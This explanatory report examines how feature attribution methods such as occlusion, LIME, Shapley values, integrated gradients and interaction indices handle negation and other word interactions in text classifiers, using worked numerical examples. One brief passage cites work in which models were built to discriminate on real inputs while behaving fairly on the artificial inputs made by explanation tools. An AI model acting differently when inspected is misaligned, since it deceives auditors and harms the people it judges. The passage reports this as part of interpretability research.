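# Can feature attributions for text classifiers recover negation, contrast and irony? The evidence and how it is tested against ground truth

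## What feature attribution is and what recovering a negation would mean

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the parts of the input. For a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into fixed classes such as "positive" and "negative", the parts are words. Each word's attribution is a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. People usually view these numbers as a heatmap, in which each word of the text is coloured by its score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the scores as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the features.

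Negation is a problem for this scheme. In "not good", "good" counts against the text only because "not" comes before it, so part of the output comes from the two words together. A list with one number per word can't show that part separately. Whether the list still fairly describes what the classifier did depends on the method and on what one expects from it.

### From a text to an attribution

A classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of numbers called an embedding. Layers of arithmetic turn the embeddings into a raw score called a logit. With two classes, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 2 for "positive" becomes 0.88 and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. With more classes, each class has its own logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities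 that sum to one.

If a classifier gives a review a score of 0.12, we know that the model leans towards "negative", but not which words led to that score. An attribution estimates how much each word contributed to a stated target, such as the logit or the probability. The choice of target can change how important a word looks. A word that raises the logit from 6 to 8 raises the probability only from 0.998 to 0.9997, so it looks important on the first scale and almost irrelevant on the second. Sarpong and Commey use the logit, while Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran their tests with both in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*.

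Classifiers are easier to explain with feature attribution than generative models are. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that a classifier has one output to explain, whereas a generative model writes one token at a time and each token becomes input for the next. When Nguyen explained such a model's answers token by token, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the user's question received 25%.

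Attribution also needs a way to represent a word's absence. The contribution of "good" is relative to a text without it, but a network cannot process a gap in its input, so the analyst fills the gap with a baseline: a mask, padding, a zero vector or a sampled replacement. v(S) denotes the model's output when only the words in set S are present and baselines replace the rest. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, warn that a text full of baselines may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and that the model may behave erratically on it.

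### The main families

In the table, N is the set of all words in the text, f is the logit, xᵢ is the embedding of word i and x′ᵢ is its baseline.

| Method | Score of word i |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | v(N) − v(N without i): the change when a baseline replaces the word |
| LIME | the word's weight in a simple linear model, fitted to the classifier's outputs on many copies of the text with random words deleted |
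| Shapley-based methods, including SHAP | the word's average effect on v over all orders in which the words could be added |
| Saliency | ∂f/∂xᵢ, the slope of the output with respect to the word's embedding, shortened to a single number |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average slope ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from the baseline text to the real one |
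| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | the share of the logit that reaches the word when the method hands the logit back layer by layer, dividing it at each unit in proportion to what each input contributed |

Occlusion, LIME and most Shapley-based methods only require running the model on altered texts, while the others need access to its internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Its fit gives more weight to altered texts that are close to the original. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proved that only one set of additive scores has all the desirable properties they list.

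Integrated gradients fix a problem with using the slope at a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a tiny network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so saliency gives the input a score of zero, although the input produced the entire output. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slopes between the baseline and the real input, and the resulting scores add up to the difference between the outputs on those two inputs. Analysts also often reduce saliency's slope vector to its length, which is never negative, so the result cannot show that "not" pushed the score down.

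These methods disagree. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which, for the same model, the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from one form of saliency, the lowest from gradient times input and from LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. Some of this disagreement is error, but some arises because the methods define credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the 1, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally. They call the choice "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should publish the assumptions with it.

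### Three sentences

"Not good" is the smallest case of words that must be combined. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Language Models Process Negation* that adding up evidence word by word does not suit this case because "not" can apply to any concept, so on its own it gives no information about what the answer should be.

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) compares heatmaps using a line from a film review, condensed here to "It is easy to love her, but her choices are hard to understand". Its sentiment depends on combining more words. "Easy" goes with "love" and "hard" with "understand", which gives two clauses of opposite sentiment. When "but" joins them, the second clause usually determines the overall sentiment. Swapping the clauses gives "Her choices are hard to understand, but it is easy to love her", which sounds favourable even though the words are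 the same.

The ironic sentence "Great, another delay." has no cue word. "Great" is negative only in combination with "another delay", and only for a reader or model that has learned, at least roughly, that delays are unwelcome. "Great, another discount" may be sincere.

A heatmap fits none of them well. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, state but do not endorse the assumption behind heatmaps as explanations, that different parts of the input contribute independently. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their method did not address interactions between features. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still gives this limitation as the reason for moving from single tokens to pairs and groups.

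### What "recover" can mean

The weakest requirement for recovering a negation is that the explanation give the negation cue the right sign. If the target is the logit for "positive", "not" should score below zero in "not good" and above zero in "not bad". A stronger requirement is that the explanation include a score for "not" and "good" together. The strongest is that the explanation match the computation the model ran. A method can meet one of these requirements and fail another, as two invented classifiers show.

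| | Classifier that reverses "good" | Classifier that only adds word weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, both words absent | 0 | 4 |
| Logit, "not" alone | 0 | 0 |
| Logit, "good" alone | 2 | 2 |
| Logit, "not good" | −2 | −2 |
| Occlusion score of "not" | −4 | −4 |
| Occlusion score of "good" | −2 | −2 |
| Joint score | −4 | 0 |

The occlusion score of "not" is the logit of "not good" minus the logit of "good" alone: −2 − 2 = −4, which has the right sign. But the adding classifier, which starts every text at 4, subtracts 4 for "not" and subtracts 2 for "good", produces the same occlusion scores without treating "not" as a negation. It would also subtract 4 for "not" in "not bad". A real model could plausibly behave this way. Bastings and colleagues note that classifiers trained to detect contradictions between sentences are notorious for relying on the mere presence of negation words. The right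 sign on "not good" is therefore weak evidence of a recovered negation until someone has also tested "not bad".

An attribution score with the correct sign does not necessarily have the correct size. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions with the effects of directly intervening on internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, in a sentiment task. They argue that correctly identifying an effect's direction and correctly identifying its importance are separate properties that need separate tests.

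The joint score in the table is the logit of "not good", minus that of "not" alone, minus that of "good" alone, plus the logit with both words absent. It separates the two classifiers, with a value of −4 for one and 0 for the other. Occlusion misses this difference because it never runs the model with both words absent. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, examined a rule that shows a similar problem in LIME. The rule labels a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". For a review containing all three words, LIME gives "not" and "bad" the same positive weight and "good" a larger one. Lopardo and Garreau count it in LIME's favour that it identifies every word that matters, with the right sign. But equal weights on "not" and "bad" would also fit a rule in which each word helps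 on its own, so a reader could not tell from the weights that "bad" does nothing without "not".

Even a correct joint score does not show how the classifier computed its output. Suppose a third classifier has memorised "not good" as a fixed phrase worth −4 but has no general rule for "not". It gives the same logits on the four inputs in the table as the classifier that reverses "good", so any method that uses only v returns the same results for both, including the joint score. The two classifiers give different logits for "not nice". There is similar uncertainty about how real models handle negation. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways a language model might process "not gas". It could suppress words related to gas, or it could build an internal representation of "not gas" that favours liquids and solids. They found both mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the second more prominent.

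### Faithful, plausible, or neither

The strongest of these demands is called faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a heatmap with the words that human annotators marked as important. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such comparisons cannot measure faithfulness. Anyone who could judge by eye whether a heatmap is faithful would already understand the model and not need the heatmap. Annotators also mark the words a model ought to use, which may differ from the ones it does use.

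An attribution can also help people without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show what the classifier relied on.

Suppose a classifier labels "not good" positive, and the heatmap highlights "good" but gives "not" a score of zero. If the model gives the same logit with and without "not", zero is the correct score, and a strong negative score would be misleading. Even recent models sometimes ignore negations. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that eight language models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models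 repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. These questions had free answers rather than sentiment labels, but the results show that we can't assume a capable model used the "not".

A model can respond to a negation and still answer wrongly. Zhou and colleagues gave six open models pairs of prompts that differed only in the negation. On the negated prompts, the models scored the correct answer higher only 45% to 58% of the time. In at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the logits in the correct direction, but often not far enough to make the correct answer score higher. This comparison is effectively occlusion of the negation. For many of these failures, a faithful heatmap would show "not" with the correct sign, outweighed by something else.

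An odd heatmap can reveal a flaw in the model. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, but the classifier's reliance on them made sense given its training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Bastings and colleagues cite similar work on film reviews, in which sentiment classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, largely ignored the text once it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". For such a review, a heatmap that highlights the rating and leaves "not good" unmarked may be quite accurate.

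Sometimes a reader expects a score to measure something different from what the method computes. Murdoch and colleagues object that older methods score "favorite" as neutral or negative in "used to be my favorite", although the word is strongly positive by itself. The objection is fair if the score is supposed to give the word's own sentiment, but occlusion measures how removing the word changes the logit. In the table above, removing "good" from "not good" raises the logit from −2 to 0, so −2 is the correct occlusion score for "good", though it may look strange.

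These cases are hard to tell apart in an ordinary trained network. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of separated faults in the model from faults in the method or side effects of altering the input, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of small networks by hand so that the correct heatmap was known in advance.

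## How Shapley values split the credit for "not good"

Occlusion measures each word's effect only while every other word is present. Shapley values also measure it while some or all of the other words are missing, and average the results. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players earn a payoff together and must divide it. In a text classifier, the words are the players, and v(S) corresponds to the payoff that a group S could earn by itself.

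### The formula and its axioms

For a text N with n words, the Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of other words, including the empty set. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all n! possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second bracket is the change in output when word i joins S. The sum is therefore the average change over all orders.

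"Not good" has only two orders. The table follows the logit of the earlier classifier that reverses "good" as each word comes in.

| Order | Effect of adding "good" | Effect of adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | from 0 to 2: +2 | from 2 to −2: −4 |
| "not", then "good" | from 0 to −2: −2 | from 0 to 0: 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −2 |

"Not" has the right sign. "Good" gets zero because it raises the logit by 2 in one order and lowers it by 2 in the other, and the two effects cancel. A heatmap would leave "good" uncoloured, wrongly suggesting that the classifier had ignored it.

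Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the payoff satisfies a short list of axioms. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) lists four. Completeness, also called efficiency, requires the scores to add up to v(N) minus v(nothing), which here is −2. Symmetry requires equal scores for two words that have the same effect on every set of other words. The dummy axiom gives zero to a word that never changes the output. Linearity, or additivity, requires that when two value functions are added, each word's score for the sum equals the sum of its scores for the two functions. Shapley's own list, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, has three axioms, because his version of efficiency already covers players who contribute nothing.

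The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any word that has no effect. But a word can also score zero because it has large effects that cancel, as "good" does here.

### Sharing out the joint term

Calculating the same scores from Harsanyi dividends makes the source of that zero easier to see. These dividends split the output into one term for each set of words. A set's dividend is its v(S) minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes it as the additional benefit from inputs acting together, beyond what they contribute singly or in smaller groups. For two words, the dividend is the joint score from the earlier example with two invented classifiers.

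*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) restates an old theorem that if each set's dividend is split equally among its words, a word's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. In "not good", the dividend of "good" is +2, the dividend of "not" is 0, and the dividend of the pair is the joint score, −4. Each word gets half of the −4, so the Shapley value of "good" is 2 − 2 = 0 and that of "not" is 0 − 2 = −2.

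Shapley values split the −4 interaction equally between "not" and "good", so it can't be recovered from the scores alone. A classifier that only adds up word weights, 0 for "good" and −2 for "not", would produce the same scores with no interaction at all.

| | Reverses "good" | Adds 0 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| v("good") | 2 | 0 |
| v("not") | 0 | −2 |
| v("not good") | −2 | −2 |
| Dividend of the pair | −4 | 0 |
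| Shapley value of "good" | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of "not" | −2 | −2 |

The heatmaps are identical, although one classifier applies a negation and the other simply treats "not" as negative and gives "good" no weight. Shapley values do better than occlusion on the adding classifier from the earlier example, which started every text at 4 and had the same occlusion scores as the reversing one. Its Shapley values are −2 for "good" and −4 for "not", which distinguish it from the reversing classifier. But for any classifier and any text, an additive classifier that uses the Shapley values as its weights will have the same heatmap. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe Shapley attribution as a way to summarise 2ᵈ values in d numbers. For a ten-word sentence, it reduces 1,024 values of v to ten scores.

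Real models also produce large joint terms. Chen and Guo used BART-Large-MNLI, an older open language model, to classify sentences by industry. For "The company is a leading marketplace", the model gave "finance" a probability of 0.16. Inserting "AI" before "marketplace" lowered it to 0.03, inserting "lending" raised it to 0.82, and inserting both gave 0.33. The Shapley value of "AI" is −0.31. The dividends, calculated from the same four probabilities, are −0.13 for "AI", +0.66 for "lending" and −0.36 for the pair. Half of the joint term, −0.18, goes to "AI" and makes up more than half of its Shapley value. That value therefore matches neither the 0.13 drop that "AI" causes by itself nor the 0.49 drop it causes next to "lending".

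For negation, the joint terms can dominate. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) split a BERT sentiment classifier's output on "not very good" into terms for sets of words, using relevance propagated back through the network rather than masking. The sets "not very good" and "not good" had the largest terms, and the others were weak. Dividing those terms equally among their words would spread most of the explanation over words that have little effect by themselves.

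### Other methods on the same two words

| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Occlusion | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients, for f = 2g(1 − 2n) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Gradient times input, for the same f | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| LIME, in a long text with near-equal sample weights | about 0 | about −2 | about −2 |

Schnake and colleagues show that occlusion and Shapley values differ only in how they weight the dividends. Occlusion gives a word the whole dividend of every set it belongs to, while Shapley values split each dividend equally among the words in the set. In "not good", occlusion gives each word the full −4, so its scores add up to −6 although the logit changed by only −2.

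Gradient methods need a function that is also defined for values between absent and present. Let g stand for "good" and n for "not", with 0 for absent and 1 for present. Then f = 2g(1 − 2n) gives the correct logit for all four texts. Integrated gradients average the slopes along the straight line on which g and n both equal t, as t rises from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to g is 2(1 − 2t), which averages 0. The slope with respect to n is −4t, which averages −2. Gradient times input uses only the slopes at the end of the line, which are −2 for g and −4 for n.

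Integrated gradients and gradient times input agree with Shapley values and occlusion partly by luck. The function f = 2g(1 − 2n²) produces the same four logits, but integrated gradients now give "good" 0.67 and "not" −2.67, and gradient times input gives −2 and −8. Both methods' scores depend on how the network behaves on in-between inputs, such as half a "not", that never occur in real text.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) proves that with enough altered copies of the text, LIME's weights settle near fixed values, and derives a formula for these values. The formula is linear in the model, so one can break a classifier into simple pieces, explain each piece and add up the explanations. One such piece outputs 1 if a text contains all the words in a given set, and 0 otherwise. For this piece, LIME gives every word in the set the same weight and all other words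 a weight near zero.

If the text is long and LIME weights all the altered copies about equally, each word in a set of p words gets a weight of roughly 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)). That is 1 for a single word, 0.5 each for a pair and 0.3 each for three words. The reversing classifier is 2 times the piece for "good" minus 4 times the piece for "not" and "good" together, so LIME gives "good" 2 − 2 = 0 and "not" −2. These match the Shapley values, so LIME has the same blind spot. The theory also explains why Lopardo and Garreau found equal weights on "not" and "bad" in their rule with "good", because LIME treats words that are tested together equally.

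LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so a review with "not good" in one sentence and "not bad" in another gets one score for both uses of "not". The sign of a score can also depend on the bandwidth, which controls how strongly LIME favours copies close to the original. When Mardaoui and Garreau varied the bandwidth, the score for the word "came" in one review went from negative to positive. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

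### What the classifier reads when a word is missing

The example assumed that v("not") = 0, but in practice the value depends on how the analyst removes "good". The analyst can delete the word or keep its place in the sentence with a substitute. The substitute can be a mask token, which stands in for hidden words when models like BERT are trained, a padding token, which normally fills up short texts to a standard length, or a word sampled from other texts or from a language model. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for the Python package shapiq, uses mask tokens and shifts the scale so that a fully masked text counts as 0. The shift doesn't affect the Shapley values, because it changes every v(S) by the same amount, but it hides any sentiment the classifier assigns to a fully masked text.

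The choice is unusually important for negation. Deleting "not" from "The film is not good" leaves "The film is good", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "good" leaves the fragment "The film is not". The classifier was presumably trained on thousands of sentences like the first and hardly any like the second, so v("good") is a reasonable measurement and v("not") is closer to a guess.

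If the classifier gives the fragment a logit of a instead of 0, the Shapley value of "good" becomes −a/2 and that of "not" becomes −2 + a/2. A slightly negative logit of a = −1 gives "good" a score of +0.5, while any positive logit makes its score negative. The sign of "good" in the heatmap therefore depends entirely on how the classifier scores an ungrammatical fragment. The sign of "not" is much less sensitive, since it turns positive only if a exceeds 4.

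Sampled replacements avoid fragments but raise the question of whether the sample should depend on the remaining words. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call this choice a catch-22. Their examples are not about text but easily apply to it.

Conditional methods draw replacements that fit the remaining words, so the classifier mostly reads natural text. But a word can then get credit for what it predicts about other words. For example, suppose a classifier ignores the word "sequel", but reviews of sequels tend to be harsh. Whenever "sequel" remains, the sampler fills the gaps with harsher words and v falls, so "sequel" gets a negative score even though the classifier ignores it. Some researchers welcome this because it can expose a stand-in for a sensitive attribute, while others consider it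 an error. An exact calculation would also need a separate probability distribution for each of the 2ᵈ sets of words.

Interventional methods draw replacements without regard to the remaining words. A feature that the model ignores then always gets zero, but the model has to process inputs unlike anything in its training data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which always equals the product of the other two. Replacing only the third breaks that rule, so the explanation depends on how the model behaves on impossible inputs. They cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that an explanation method generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. SHAP's definition is conditional, but KernelSHAP, its standard sampling algorithm,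 draws replacements as if features were independent.

The rows below use invented numbers to show how much the treatment of absent words changes the scores for "not good". In every row, v(nothing) is 0 and v("not good") is −2.

| Treatment of the absent word | v("good") | v("not") | Score of "good" | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, and the classifier treats the fragment as neutral | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
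| Deletion, and the classifier treats the fragment as mildly negative | 2 | −1 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Put the word back at random, half the time | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Conditional sampler that writes "not" before "good" one time in ten, and "good" or "bad" equally often after "not" | 1.6 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |

All four rows describe the same classifier. "Not" stays clearly negative throughout, while "good" is positive, zero or negative depending on the row.

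The scores also depend on the number of players. Kumar and colleagues show that a conditional method changes its scores when one feature gets an exact duplicate, even though the model computes effectively the same function. Tokenizers create a related problem under masking. Suppose a tokenizer splits the negation into two pieces and the reversal works only when both are present. The dividend of −4 is then divided equally among three tokens instead of two, so the score for "good" includes only a third of it and rises from 0 to +0.67.

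### Allowing only grammatical groups

If fragments cause the trouble, one remedy is to leave them out of the calculation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes a related suggestion on logical grounds. Every coalition is acceptable in Shapley's games, but some sets of features perhaps should not count in an explanation, and counting them may be one cause of misleading scores. For text, grammar is an obvious guide to which sets to allow.

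*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) uses a parser to divide a sentence into phrases, then smaller phrases, then words. At each level it treats every phrase as a single player, always removing or keeping its words together. At the level where "not good" is one phrase, it gets a single score of −2. This avoids the odd zero on "good" but doesn't show how the words combine, because the reversing classifier and the additive rival both get −2 for the phrase. Grouping also changes the scores in longer sentences. If "plot", "not" and "good" share a dividend of −3, word-level scores give "not" and "good" a combined −2 from it, while treating "not good" as one player gives the phrase half, or −1.5.

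Mosca and colleagues' first version of GrammarSHAP filled gaps with material from other texts, as SHAP usually does. When a separator token from that material replaced a word, it changed the sentence length and received a high attribution itself. Switching to mask tokens removed this artefact and made the method about 60 times faster. On a laptop, an explanation took about three minutes, compared with an hour for adding up word-level KernelSHAP scores and two seconds for PartitionSHAP, which groups words in pairs. In their examples, GrammarSHAP picked out positive phrases in negative reviews that the word-level version missed. They compared the methods' explanations only by inspecting such examples, so the paper provides evidence that the heatmaps are more plausible but little evidence about their faithfulness.

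Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) keep words as the players in *SyntaxShap* and restrict the coalitions instead. They designed the method to explain the next token a language model generates, but the same rule works for a classifier. A dependency parser arranges the words in a tree, with the main word at the top and every other word below the one it depends on. An allowed coalition at a given level contains every word from the higher levels, any selection of words from that level, and none from lower levels. A word's score is the unweighted average of its effects when it joins the allowed coalitions from its own level and from higher ones.

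In "not good", "good" is the main word and "not" depends on it. "Good" can join only the empty set, so its score is +2. "Not" can join the empty set or "good", with effects of 0 and −4, so its score is −2. These scores add up to 0 rather than the logit of −2, because SyntaxShap doesn't satisfy the efficiency axiom. Many readers will still find them more sensible than the Shapley values of 0 and −2. The formula also still uses the classifier's output for the fragment "not" by itself.

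The scores also depend on the parser's grammatical conventions. In "The film is not good", some parsers put "is" at the top of the tree, with "film", "not" and "good" side by side below it. If "film" and "is" have no effect on the logit, "good" now gets +0.4 and "not" gets −1.6, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

Amara and colleagues tested whether the scores identify the words that the model relies on. They kept the top-scoring half of each sentence, blanked out the rest, and measured how much probability the model's ten most likely next tokens lost, where a smaller loss is better. On a set of general factual statements, the loss for Mistral 7B was 0.64 with SyntaxShap, 0.71 with random scores and 0.79 with ordinary sampled Shapley values. With GPT-2, SyntaxShap did worse than ordinary Shapley values, with a loss of 0.35 against 0.28, and removing one word at a time gave 0.26. Using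 grammar therefore did not reliably help, even in the SyntaxShap designers' own test. They ran a separate test on pairs of sentences with and without a negation.

### Objections and replies

Kumar and colleagues doubt that Shapley's axioms suit explanations. They mainly criticise additivity, quoting game theorists who call it mathematically convenient and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". For a model that adds up independent features, the Shapley values reproduce the model's weights, as one would hope. For a model that multiplies independent features centred on zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one value is far larger than the rest. Negation works more like multiplication than addition, so this criticism applies to "not good".

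They also argue that people usually want to know why one outcome occurred instead of another. For "not good", a natural question is why the classifier predicted "negative" when it would have predicted "positive" without "not". The occlusion score of −4 measures that difference directly. The Shapley value of −2 averages this −4 with the effect of adding "not" to an empty text, which hardly anybody would ask about. A Shapley value is also a poor guide to action. In one of their examples, the output is 2 − (x − 1)² and the input is x = 1. The input's Shapley value is +2, but increasing x lowers the output. They also cite a study of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues, in which many participants misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

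Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a more radical criticism, based on logic, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already shown that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score and a relevant one zero. *A Refutation* proves that such cases exist for arbitrarily many yes-or-no features, and that an irrelevant feature can even have the largest score of all.

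One of their examples resembles a negation because one of its three features, like "not", matters only through its effect on the others. When this third feature is off, the output copies the first feature, and when it is on, the output copies the second. With all three on, the scores are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. The third feature gets no credit, although it and the second feature together guarantee the output.

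Their criterion gives a less obvious result for "not good" itself. Take a classifier that outputs 1 for "positive" if "good" is present and "not" is absent, and 0 otherwise. In "not good", the word "not" alone guarantees an output of 0, so no minimal reason for the prediction includes "good", which makes it irrelevant in their sense. They define v(S) as the average output over all settings of the missing features, which gives "good" a Shapley value of +0.125 and "not" −0.375. Huang and Marques-Silva would count the +0.125 as misleading because "good" is irrelevant. A defender could answer that "good" does raise the output whenever "not" is missing, and that a score for average influence should reflect this. The two sides disagree about what a score should measure, which the proofs can't settle.

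The proofs also don't establish how often the problem arises. For yes-or-no functions of four features, they guarantee that an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score in at least about 250 of the 65,536 functions. Huang and Marques-Silva describe their bounds as loose, so the true share may be much higher.

Chen and Guo defend Shapley values by proving that, with a fixed baseline text, the scores behave sensibly in certain cases. If adding a word never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the text, that word can't get a negative score. If one word always produces a higher output than another in the same position, it scores at least as high. Their tests with FinBERT, a sentiment model for financial text, fit the theory. In a sentence about a company's earnings, "strong" scored 0.95 and "stable" scored 0.57 in the same place.

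Negation breaks the first condition. "Good" raises the logit when "not" is absent and lowers it when "not" is present, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the sign of its score. "Not" never raises the logit within "not good", which explains why its negative score is so stable. But Chen and Guo require the condition to hold for every possible wording of the rest of the text, and "not" fails it if that wording could include "bad".

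Il Idrissi and colleagues concede that the axioms do little to justify Shapley values as explanations. The axioms govern only how to divide the dividends, and no rule of division can fix a badly chosen v(S). They would keep only the efficiency axiom, because it ties the scores to the output being explained, and they focus on finding a better v(S). For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated inputs, the usual conditional v(S) mixes the correlation into both scores. A newer definition removes it and gives the first input x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and the second x₂ + x₁x₂/2. This is more faithful to the model's formula, as Il Idrissi and colleagues say. But it still splits the product x₁x₂ equally between the two inputs, and in "not good" that equal split leaves "good" with a score of zero.

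## Methods that score combinations of words

Shapley values give "good" a score of zero because they split the joint term of −4 equally between "not" and "good". Some methods instead keep the −4 whole and report it beside the scores of the single words. Others also give "not good" a score, but it measures something else, and a classifier that only adds up word weights can get the same score. The four values of the classifier that reverses "good" are enough to show the differences: v(nothing) = 0, v("not") = 0, v("good") = 2 and v("not good") = −2.

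### Shapley scores for pairs

Interaction indices start from the effect of adding two words together, minus the effects of adding each of them separately:

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Here S is a set of other words already present. "Not good" has no other words, so S is empty and the result is again the joint score of −4. In a longer text the pair has a separate value for every possible S, and an index averages these values. *Joint Shapley Values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) sets out the main formulas side by side. In the table, n is the number of words in the text, s is the number of words in S, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

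| Index | Weight of Δᵢⱼ(S) |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1 / [(n − 1) · C(n − 2, s)] |
| Shapley-Taylor index, for pairs | 2 / [n · C(n − 1, s)] |

With two words, both weights equal 1, so both indices give "not good" a score of −4, but they score the single words differently. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each word its value when it stands alone, 2 for "good" and 0 for "not", and the three scores add up to the logit of −2. The Shapley interaction index gives each word its Shapley value, 0 for "good" and −2 for "not". These values already include the interaction, so adding the pair's −4 would count it twice.

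In longer texts, the pair scores also differ, because the Shapley-Taylor index puts more weight on small sets S. Suppose "not", "very" and "good" have a dividend of −3 that arises only when all three are present. The Shapley interaction index gives each of the three pairs half of it, −1.5, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair a third, −1.

Pair scores can also cancel, as the score of "good" did. Harris and colleagues describe a three-player game whose value is 1 if at least two players take part and 0 otherwise. A classifier would behave this way if it called a review positive only when at least two of three words of praise were present. Any two of the words have a joint effect of +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0 for every pair, although the classifier responds only to combinations of words. The Shapley-Taylor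 index gives each pair 1/3 if pairs are the largest groups it scores. If it also scores the triple, each pair gets 1 and the triple gets −2. A pair score of zero therefore doesn't prove that two words act independently.

The problem with fragments also affects the indices. If the fragment "not" has a logit of −1 instead of 0, the pair's score changes from −4 to −3.

### Scoring the group as one unit

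Jumelet and Zuidema describe two simpler methods that don't need the value of the fragment. Group ablation removes the two words from the full text and records the change, v(N) − v(N without i and j). Archipelago keeps only the two words and subtracts the value of an empty text, v({i, j}) − v(nothing). For "not good", both give −2 − 0 = −2. In a longer text the results differ, because group ablation also includes the pair's interactions with the rest of the text, which Archipelago leaves out.

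Like GrammarSHAP's score for the phrase, this −2 is the same for the classifier that adds 0 for "good" and −2 for "not". Archipelago partly addresses this by detecting, before scoring, pairs of words whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and clustering those pairs into groups. It would find no such pair in the adding classifier, so it would never treat "not good" as a group.

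Joint Shapley values extend the method of adding words to a text in random order by allowing groups of up to k words to be added at once. Every possible next addition is equally likely, and a group's score is the average change it causes by being added as a unit. For "not good" with k = 2, the first addition is "good", "not" or both together, each with probability 1/3. Adding the pair together changes the logit by −2, so the pair scores −2/3. Adding "not" has no effect when it comes first but changes the logit by −4 when it follows "good", so "not" scores −4/3. "Good" again scores 0.

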